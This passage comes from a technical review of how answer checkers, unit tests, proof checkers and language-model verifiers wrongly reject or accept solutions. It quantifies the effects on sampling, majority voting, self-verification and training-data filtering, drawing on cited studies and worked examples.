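False negatives matter less here than false positives. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, if the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the system can generate another. If this happens to half of all valid proofs, the search needs twice as many attempts on average. The search fails completely only if the checker rejects every valid proof that the generator can write.

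A proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Wang and colleagues describe translating ordinary mathematics into formal language as a significant challenge that limits the use of proof checkers. Small differences in convention can change a theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 1 from the natural number 0 gives 0, so the formula (n − 1) + 1 = n is false when n = 0. A translator can also write contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows.

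More sampling can't correct a wrong translation, and on hard problems mistranslations can make up most of the apparent successes. Suppose that 5% of hard theorems are mistranslated into trivial statements and the rest are translated faithfully. If the generator can prove all of the trivial statements but only 1% of the faithful ones, then out of 1,000 theorems it will prove 50 mistranslated statements and about 10 faithful ones. Someone still has to compare each proved statement with the original problem, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

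## Correct solutions that the verifier rejects

Most verifiers that reject correct solutions also accept wrong ones, unlike proof checkers. Sampling more solutions does not always make up for the correct ones the verifier rejects. Many of these rejections are unrelated to whether the mathematics or the program is right.

### How an answer checker loses a correct answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a solution, normalises it to remove differences in notation, and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a solution ends with "The answer is 0.5." A checker that looks only inside a marked box extracts nothing. One that takes the words after "is" may keep the full stop and fail to read "0.5." as a number. Even a checker that correctly extracts "0.5" will reject the solution if it compares the answer with "1/2" as text.

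Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these losses with metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their values, then ran four widely used checkers on each pair of original and rewritten answers. Every rejection was therefore a false negative, and nobody had to judge it by hand. The table shows the percentage of rewritten answers that three of the checkers rejected. Two of the three are settings of the Math-Verify library, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for formulas. A dash marks answer forms outside a checker's intended scope.

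| What the rewriting changed | Math-Verify, plain | Math-Verify, LaTeX | DeepSeek-Math string rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces, line breaks, punctuation | 50.0 | 37.2 | 4.4 |
| Markers around a formula | 48.8 | under 1 | 2.1 |
| Fraction or decimal form | 19.1 | under 1 | 25.4 |
| Square roots | – | 0.2 | 35.1 |
| Sets | – | 37.5 | – |
| Style of brackets | – | 18.7 | under 1 |
| All forms within scope | 46.2 | 20.1 | 4.8 |

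Most wrongful rejections happen because the verifier doesn't normalise answers properly. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of failures in the LaTeX setting. It accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A few lines of code to clean up answers before checking them would prevent most of these errors.

The string rules look best partly because their 4.8% rejection rate leaves out unreduced fractions (such as 2/4 for 1/2) and rewritten sets, all of which they rejected. Including these forms raises the rate to 13%.

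The fourth checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. It crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the others. A filter that keeps only accepted solutions would discard that 12.7%. The numerical comparison allows an error of one part in 10,000, which prevents some false negatives but also means that the checker accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000.

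Xin tested extraction separately, because some checkers expect a bare answer. When a correct answer followed the words "The answer is", the three checkers, in the order shown in the table, accepted 28%, 40% and 49% of cases. For boxed answers, the figures were 8%, 75% and 0%. A developer who passes boxed answers to the string rules without removing the box would lose every correct solution.

Models do not write all these forms equally often, so the audit does not give t for real solutions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimated t from model outputs, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. On solutions from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, more than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But t fell to 0.78 on the hardest mathematics set, and to 0.47 for one checker on general science questions, whose answers take more varied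 forms.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 solutions that a popular checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. Because the 38.5% is a share of rejected solutions rather than correct ones, it is not the false-negative rate 1 − t. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

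Errors like these make problems look harder than they are. Early in a training run on difficult problems, the checker found no correct solution among eight samples for 50% of the problems. The figure was 35% according to the language models' labels, so the checker had missed a correct solution for nearly a third of the problems that seemed unsolved.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Unit tests can reject a correct program because they require something the task description doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such task, from a benchmark of real software fixes, which is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a program that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests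 check its behaviour.

OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The sample favours flawed tasks because bad tests make models fail, but even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, although some of those have tests that are too weak rather than too strict.

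People wrote those tests, usually to check one specific code change. A model that writes tests can make the same mistake, and it can also get the expected output wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an audit of model-written tests meant to repair weak test suites. In that audit, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

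Adding tests can never let more wrong programs pass, but it can make correct programs fail. If each test wrongly fails a correct program 5% of the time, independently of the others, then the share of correct programs that pass is t = 0.95 with one test and t = 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 with ten. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports both effects from adding generated tests to 257 programming problems. False positives fell on 120 of them, but on some problems known-correct programs began to fail, either because a test was invalid or because its input was so large that the program ran out of time. Developers can catch such tests by running them on a program they already know to be correct, but they may not have one for a hard problem.

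### Demanding that every test pass

When filtering training data, one compromise is to keep programs that pass most of their tests rather than all of them. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* by fine-tuning Command 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the solutions and the tests. Every training set contained 70,000 of these solutions, alongside a fixed set of public code and a small share of other tasks, so a stricter filter did not mean a smaller dataset. The results are averages over three training runs, and gains are percentage-point increases in the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

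Raising the number of tests per problem from one to two improved the trained model by 3 points. Requiring three or four passes made it worse than requiring two, and the stricter filters also removed a larger share of the hard problems. Required pass rates of 60% to 80% worked better than 100% in most of the four programming languages when the number of tests was fixed and the required rate varied from 10% to 100%.

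Whether a looser threshold helps depends on the tests. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, reducing the required pass rate from 100% to 70% lowered the score by half a point when the model had written tests from the problem description alone. It raised the score by 1 point when the model had also seen a candidate solution and a first set of tests, and was told to target edge cases. A program that fails 30% of simple tests is probably wrong, but if the tests are demanding, the program may have a small flaw or a test may be bad. These differences are small, since 1 point on LBPP is about six problems.

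The mix of problems had a larger effect. With the threshold at 60%, a training set with 40% hard problems and 20% easy ones, as rated by a language model, beat the reverse mix by 6 points. This suggests that a strict filter can hurt training more by removing hard problems than it helps by removing wrong programs. It does not show that loose filtering is good in itself, since both sets used the same threshold.

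Gureja and colleagues also replaced one test-writing model with three, keeping the problems and the number of tests the same. The trained model gained 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, and lost 1 in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. The C++ and Java benchmarks have only 375 problems each, so the gains are about 11 problems in C++ and 4 in Java. Using three models did not help in Python, where the evidence is better because the benchmark has more than 2,700 problems.

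Junior programmers wrote further tests for 300 Python samples to check what the filter was discarding. Of the programs that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed the programmers' tests. Some of these may still be wrong, because the programmers' tests can miss faults too. But correctness did matter for training. On a fixed set of problems, a model trained on solutions that passed was 3 points better than one trained on solutions that failed.

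### Whether the system can simply sample again

Drawing more samples can make up for false negatives if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, as with a proof checker, and rejects correct ones at random. If it accepts a fraction t of correct solutions, the effective solve rate falls from p to tp, and the chance of accepting a correct solution within n samples is 1 − (1 − tp)ⁿ. Iyengar shows that a few false positives change little at small budgets, since a false positive rate of f lowers the success rate by at most n × f. With 64 samples and f = 0.1%, the limit is 6.4 percentage points.

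When the verifier accepts a larger fraction f of incorrect solutions, rejecting correct ones also lowers precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Sampling more solutions can't raise precision. If 5% of sampled solutions are correct (p = 0.05) and f = 0.2, cutting the fraction of correct solutions accepted, t, from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces precision from 17% to 10%.

Sampling again also depends on the verifier's errors being independent within a problem. A verifier that cannot parse intervals will reject every correct solution to a problem whose answer is an interval, however many are sampled. The table compares independent and systematic errors for 64 samples and a verifier with f = 0 that rejects half of all correct solutions. In the third column it rejects them at random, and in the fourth it rejects all correct solutions to half of the problems and none to the others.

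| Solve rate p | No false negatives | Random rejections | Rejections concentrated in half the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 80% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 3% | 3% |

On easy problems, random rejections do little harm because the generator writes many correct solutions. When each sample has only a 1% chance of being correct (p = 0.01), a set of 64 samples that contains any correct solution usually contains just one, and if the verifier rejects it, none are left. So on hard problems, random false negatives do almost as much harm as concentrated ones.

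Real checker errors tend to cluster by problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked at 24,998 groups of eight solutions, each group written by a small model for a single problem. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53, where 0 means independence and 1 means all eight verdicts are right or wrong together. Eight verdicts with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Clustering was strong for intervals and square roots and close to zero for answers with units. Some of the clustering may come from differences in problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate from answer form.

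### Rejecting correct candidates before a vote

False negatives do the most damage when a system draws a fixed number of candidates, filters them, and takes a majority vote among the rest, because each correct candidate the filter removes is a lost vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured this on word problems about planning, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The generator translates the problem into equations, and a solver computes the best achievable value. Candidates with the same value count as votes for the same answer.

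One filter in the study tests whether a candidate has ignored a limit stated in the problem. It cuts a capacity, such as the available labour, to a thousandth and rejects the candidate if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. But a correct model can fail this test if a tighter limit elsewhere already determines the plan. The filter rejected 54.9% of 326 correct models built from NL4OPT, a benchmark with human annotations, so t is 0.45. Li and Hai call these rejections false positives because their tests look for faults, but they are false negatives for a filter meant to keep good candidates.

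The next table shows the percentage of problems each method answered correctly with eight candidates from Qwen2.5-7B. The "sound tests" are Li and Hai's own tests, which check only properties that every correct model must have. For example, extra capacity must never make the best plan worse.

| Method | NL4OPT | MAMO EasyLP |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid candidate | 36.8 | 32.1 |
| Majority vote, no filter | 39.3 | 43.6 |
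| 5% threshold filter, then vote | 37.7 | 29.8 |
| Sound-test filter, then vote | 36.4 | 42.4 |
| Vote weighted by sound tests | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| At least one candidate correct | 50.6 | 56.7 |

On MAMO EasyLP, the threshold filter lost 99 problems that plain voting had answered correctly and gained 10, and it did worse than picking a valid candidate at random. The filter's average error rates would not have predicted this. On a separate panel of deliberately damaged models, the filter accepted only 21% of the faulty ones, so t/f was about 2 and filtering should have raised the share of correct candidates.

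A likely explanation is that the filter's errors on correct models are correlated. All correct models of a problem respond the same way when a capacity changes, so the filter tends to accept or reject them together. If it rejects them all and a wrong candidate survives, the vote must return a wrong answer. If it rejects every candidate, the system falls back on the unfiltered vote, so the filter does no harm. The damage therefore depends on which wrong candidates survive as well as on t. This may be why the same filter lowered the score by only 1.6 points on NL4OPT, even though t was so low there.

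With human annotations, the sound tests rejected none of the 326 correct models. In normal use, a language model must first work out what each number in the problem means, and it sometimes mistakes a cost for a capacity. With the language model's annotations, the tests rejected 155 of the 562 NL4OPT candidates that had the right value. About a quarter of the 155 had real defects, and the rest failed because the language model had misread numbers. When Li and Hai skipped tests where the reading of a number conflicted with its use in the candidate, accuracy on NL4OPT rose from 36.4% to 41.0%, only four problems better than the plain vote. With a much stronger generator, DeepSeek-V4-flash, all the selection methods came within half a point of one another.

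### Looser thresholds, weighted votes and second checks

Lowering the threshold of a verifier that gives scores can make it accept more correct solutions, but at inference this does more harm than good on hard problems. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several verifiers on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to check. The last two columns are calculated by applying the precision formula to the verifiers' error rates.

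| Verifier | t | f | Precision at p = 0.5 | Precision at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, low threshold | 0.917 | 0.464 | 66% | 9% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 0.624 | 0.181 | 78% | 15% |
| Trained generative verifier | 0.495 | 0.063 | 89% | 29% |
| Strictest answer checker | 0.101 | 0.003 | 97% | 64% |

The strictest checker rejects nine in ten correct answers, yet at a solve rate of p = 0.05 it gives by far the purest pool. Its f is uncertain because it accepted only about 40 solutions, one of them wrong. At that solve rate, it would need about 200 samples on average to accept one correct solution, and it would never accept one written in a format it cannot parse. A less strict checker is better if it has no more false positives. Another rule-based checker in the same test had t = 0.684 and accepted no wrong solutions.

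A weighted vote counts every candidate but gives accepted ones more weight. Suppose five candidates give the right answer and four share a wrong one, and the verifier accepts one of the five and two of the four. Voting among accepted candidates gives the wrong answer, 2 to 1. If an accepted candidate instead counts as 1.5 votes and a rejected one as 1, the right answer wins, 5.5 to 5. The weight has to suit the verifier. If an accepted candidate counted as 3 votes, the wrong answer would win again, 8 to 7.

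*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a vote to choose training answers for problems without an answer key. A language model writes a short program to compute the answer, and candidates that match the program's output get extra weight. Gupta and Joshi report that this beat training with plain majority votes for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although the verifier's precision was only 25% to 39%. Hard filtering with the same verifier made results worse. In the study of planning problems, weighting was also safer than filtering, but its 0.8-point lead over the plain vote on MAMO EasyLP could have been due to chance.

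Cascades, which apply one verifier after another, can raise or lower t depending on which solutions get the second check. If a solution must pass both verifiers, the cascade loses every correct solution that either one rejects. Li and Hai put the threshold filter before their weighted vote and scored 30.0% on MAMO EasyLP, because the filter had already removed the correct candidates. Huang and colleagues instead sent only the rejected solutions to a small language model for a second check, which raised t by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

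Rechecking rejected solutions with a second model is riskier when the solve rate p is low, because nearly all the rejected solutions are wrong. Suppose an answer checker with t = 0.8 and f = 0 filters 1,000 solutions, and a model then rechecks the rejected ones, accepting half of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. At p = 0.5, the model recovers 50 correct solutions and lets in 25 wrong ones, so precision falls from 100% to 95%. At p = 0.05, it recovers 5 correct solutions and lets in about 48 wrong ones, so precision falls to 49%.

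## Problems the verifier cannot judge

Rechecking rejected solutions with a second model works only if that model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and on hard problems it often can't. A verifier's accuracy depends partly on the kind of problem.

### When checking is easier than solving

You can easily check a completed Sudoku grid by confirming that each row, column and box contains every number exactly once, but finding the missing numbers can take a long search. 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, is also easier to check than to solve. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true". Twenty variables allow about a million settings, but checking one setting takes a single reading of the list.

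Factual recall offers no shortcut for checking an answer. A model that can't recall the year of a treaty can't judge whether a proposed year is right. The method for multiplying matrices is well known, but the obvious way to check a product is to repeat the whole calculation. For two 4 × 4 matrices, that means computing 16 entries, each the sum of four products. A randomised test takes less computation. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and compares the results, but it helps only if the verifier has learned it and uses it.

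Lu and colleagues found this pattern, with larger verifier gains on Sudoku, 3SAT and competition or grade-school mathematics than on matrix products, commonsense questions and tests of specialist knowledge. However, their puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, which allow at most 256 settings. In the 3SAT problem they print, all six conditions include "d is true", so setting d to true solves it. The results therefore provide little evidence about puzzles that are hard to solve.

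*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the advantage of checking over solving as the generation-verification gap. This is the accuracy of a generator's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the verifier gain averaged over problems.

They measured the gap for models checking their own answers on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, and on 4 × 4 Sudoku. The table shows the results for four sizes of Qwen-2, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

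| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Filtering raised no model's trivia accuracy by as much as one point, though all of them had plenty of room to improve. On Sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but did not help the others. Sudoku solutions are easy to check, but that doesn't help when the verifier can't carry out the check. Most models could improve their own answers to grade-school word problems, which leads Song and colleagues to suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

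A reference answer can let a verifier judge a problem that it can't judge unaided. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 grade a smaller model's answers to the hardest level of MATH problems. They measured its agreement with a rule-based check on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.72 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it could compare them with the reference answer. With the reference answer, even a model of 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

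The reference answer is less useful when a problem has many correct answers. For example, if the task is to draw a graph that contains a cycle, checking the candidate for a cycle is easier than working out whether it is the reference graph in a different layout.

### How difficulty changes the verdicts

Zhou and colleagues studied verification without an answer key. They tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on problems from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. They sorted the problems into four equal groups by average solve rate across the 15 models, then measured how often each verifier accepted correct solutions (t) and wrong ones (f).

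Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions as problems got harder, in all three subjects and for every model family. Their detection of errors showed no steady trend. On hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce, a filter therefore tends to discard more of them without getting better at removing wrong ones.

The verifiers' written assessments suggest why. A verifier often works out its own answer and compares the candidate with it, so if its own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up matching if Bob picks either of the two balls of the repeated colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o rejected this answer on the grounds that Bob had to return one specific ball out of six.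 It then gave the probability as 1/5, although its own reasoning would give 1/6.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's assessments for mistakes in solving the problems. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. The remaining false rejections must have other causes, or contain mistakes that the second model missed.

Comparing answers this way is especially risky for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a verifier accepts a candidate only if it matches the verifier's own answer, which is right with probability a. It then accepts a correct candidate with probability t = a. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other k − 1 options, it accepts a given wrong candidate with probability f = (1 − a)/(k − 1). The filter helps only if t exceeds f, which happens exactly when a is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of random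 guessing. The table shows the effect for a = 0.3 and a generator with a solve rate of 20%.

| Answer options | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 49% |

With three options, this filter makes the pool worse. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar on the hard verbal-reasoning problems, some of which have only the options "yes", "no" and "uncertain". Balanced accuracy (the average of t and 1 − f) fell below 0.5 on these problems, which is worse than a coin toss. With ten options or a free numerical answer, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so even a weak solver can be a useful filter. In practice, models often share their most common mistakes, which makes f higher than the formula gives.

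A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On mathematics problems with average solve rates of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve them. On problems with solve rates of 20% to 30%, it levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the easiest and hardest problems, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o added little, and neither verifier produced a gain of more than about 10 points.

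As problems got harder, two versions of Qwen3 that write a long reasoning trace before the verdict accepted fewer correct solutions, as other verifiers did, but they also got worse at detecting errors. Since long reasoning is now common, this exception may be a better guide to current verifiers than the main result.

Scores that are reliable on ordinary problems can also mislead on hard ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and calibrated it on 1,024 labelled solutions. They then tested it on problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly failed before training. The judge's average estimate for the model's solutions was 0.28, but only 17% were correct. An acceptance threshold chosen on ordinary problems would therefore let through too many wrong solutions. Training on the judge's scores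 still improved the model a little.

In deployment, a problem's solve rate is unknown, so it is hard to tell when to distrust the verifier. Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty from eight answers by a small model. Their estimate is 0 if all eight agree, 1 if all eight differ, and in between it depends on how spread out the answers are. Sorting problems by this estimate produced the same trends in t and f. The estimate would fail, though, on a problem where the small model repeats one wrong answer, because the agreement would make the problem look easy.

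### Why stronger generators are harder to check

How well a verifier catches a mistake also depends on which model made it. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems where each had produced at least one wrong solution, so that differences in problem selection wouldn't distort the result. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

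Filtering is almost useless on hard problems at the higher false positive rate, f = 0.83. With a solve rate of 5%, even a verifier that accepted every correct solution would raise precision to only 6%, compared with 14% at f = 0.32. The strong generator solves more problems, but it gains less from the filter on those it still finds hard.

Weak generators make mistakes that a reader can catch without solving the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was asked for the probability that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that the sum is odd if exactly one of the choices is 2. It then added the probability of that case to the total for even sums and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. Stronger generators contradicted themselves less often, made fewer arithmetic errors and left fewer solutions unfinished. Their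 typical mistake was more like missing a case at the start and then reasoning consistently to a wrong answer.

This matches Iyengar's finding that reward models and unit tests pass more of a strong generator's wrong solutions. Song and colleagues also saw the effect on grade-school problems. With Qwen-2 72B as the verifier, filtering raised accuracy by 24.9 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter generator and by 2.4 points for the 72-billion model itself. Some of this drop in benefit is unavoidable, since a better generator has fewer mistakes to remove. When the smallest model checked the largest, filtering lowered accuracy by 4.1 points.

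The same effect lets a weaker generator catch up. On mathematics problems with average solve rates of 70% to 80%, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. These problems were fairly easy, and on hard ones a weak generator may produce no correct solution for the verifier to select.

### Models checking their own work

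Using one model as both generator and verifier avoids the need for a second model, but the verifier may repeat the generator's mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared this arrangement, called self-verification, with verification by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. They studied 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of the analysis used the 21 models that had received further training after pretraining, which came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

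The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku, 3SAT, matrix multiplication, a commonsense test, GPQA and two parts of a broad knowledge test.

Lu and colleagues first tested whether verifier gain predicts the improvement from actual resampling. For 144 pairings of 12 models, the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution, up to ten times. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last attempt counted as the answer. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairs. It doesn't confirm the predicted size of each improvement, because Lu and colleagues calculate precision from solutions pooled across problems, which can overstate the accuracy of resampling.

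Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from it. Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family than weaker solvers did. They accepted a slightly smaller share of wrong solutions from other families.

The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions, possibly because they had already checked them while writing them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These older models did gain something from a separate check.

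Suppose a model starts down 100 wrong paths and notices 70 of the mistakes while it works. The remaining 30 wrong solutions got past its own checking, so a second check of the same kind will probably accept most of them. This explanation fits the data, but the data cover only four families, and counting phrases such as "wait" doesn't show whether the model actually checked its work.

Further training also improved the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%, but it made both families more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and reduced their gain from self-verification. Their gain from checking other families' solutions increased.

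Similarity between models seems to matter more generally. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into numerical vectors that represent their wording and content, then measured how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. The closer the solutions, the more often the verifier accepted wrong ones, whether or not the models came from the same family. Closer pairs from different families also gained less from verification, but gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

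A second measure of similarity, based on how probable the verifier found the generator's text, gave the same result for false positives and for gains between families. Neither measure fully separates similarity from strength, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek models are both strong and write long traces, and strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch whether or not the verifier is similar. The families also overlap, since the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own reasoning traces. Choosing a verifier from another family is still an easy precaution, but that verifier may make the same mistakes as the generator.

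### Evidence that checking can outrun solving

More recent models give some grounds for optimism, even on very hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent olympiad-level competitions. Expert graders spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked adequate justification.

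Each of the three models then judged its own steps. On nearly all problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the generator.

Comparing a verifier's accuracy with the solve rate is a weaker test than it looks on the hardest problems. If only 30% of the steps are correct, a verifier that judges them by coin toss is right about 50% of the time, which beats the solve rate. A filter needs to accept correct steps at a much higher rate (t) than incorrect ones (f), so separate error rates for correct and incorrect steps are more informative.

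Pandit and colleagues report two averages of t and 1 − f for each verifier, from which t and f can be calculated. For whole solutions, Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the fully correct ones and 84% of the flawed ones, so t/f is only 1.2. GPT-5's scores imply a t/f of at least 6. At a solve rate of 5%, a ratio of 1.2 means that 6% of accepted solutions are correct, and a ratio of 6 means that 24% are. So a strong verifier can add information on problems of this kind, but most of the solutions it accepts may still be wrong.

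The weaker verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that two expressions were equal in general but had shown it only at one point. The human graders marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it. GPT-5 had more trouble finding Gemini's mistakes than its own, which complicates the case against self-verification. How subtle a mistake is can matter more than whether the verifier made it.

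Training can also improve a verifier on problems that its generator almost never solves. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model can often find a mistake once it sees a correct solution. They therefore give one copy of the model the reference solution and ask it to assess a wrong attempt. They then train a second copy, which becomes the verifier, to produce the same assessment without seeing the reference, and also reward it for correct verdicts.

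They tested it on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts ("hard") or in none ("hardest"). For up to 20 rounds, the verifier explained what was wrong with the solution and the generator revised it. The table gives the percentage of science problems solved.

| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, checking itself without training | 2.1 | 11.4 |
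| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The untrained verifier made almost no difference, but after training it allowed the 8-billion-parameter generator to beat a model about 30 times as large. The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the hard group, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest group, accuracy with the trained verifier was 5.5%.

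One mathematics problem illustrates the effect of training the verifier. A sequence begins with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The generator took the limit to be the average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The true limit is 1347, because the larger terms come later and stay in the averages for longer. The untrained verifier accepted 1010, and the trained one rejected it because the generator had ignored the repeated averaging.

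Not all of this improvement comes from filtering, since the verifier's comments also help the generator write new solutions. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones, the untrained verifier's comments still raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. Training also improved the verdicts, making precision three to five times as high at the same share of accepted solutions. The trained verifier also helped when the system simply drew new samples and selected one.

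The method needs reference solutions for training, and the test problems came from the same collections as the training problems, so the results show only that a verifier can learn to judge hard problems of a familiar kind. The verifier can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In one problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solution but called the elapsed time of 140 hours both wrong and right.

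### Accepting a solution only after repeated checks

A system can also make an existing verifier stricter by running it several times. Huang and Yang (2025) used this approach on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes a proof, tries to improve it, and then reviews it step by step, listing errors and gaps in the justification. It then revises the proof and repeats the process. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the review five times.

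The system solved five of the six problems whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 filled all the roles. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of 32 proofs. This is a strong result for models checking their own work, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the five checks, because the system also used different prompts and many rounds of revision. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they report from experience that it seldom missed serious errors and that running it again would very likely catch one it had missed.

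Requiring a proof to pass five checks is very effective if the checks err independently. Suppose a single check passes a correct proof with probability t = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.3. A correct proof then passes all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and a wrong one with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. The ratio of the two probabilities rises from 3 with one check to 243 with five.

Repeated checks help much less if the same wrong proofs fool the verifier every time. Suppose that 29% of wrong proofs are convincing enough to pass each check with probability 0.99, while the others pass with probability 0.02. A single check still has an f of about 0.3, but five checks reduce f only to 0.28. The table shows the resulting precision at a solve rate of 5%.

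| Rule for accepting a proof | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
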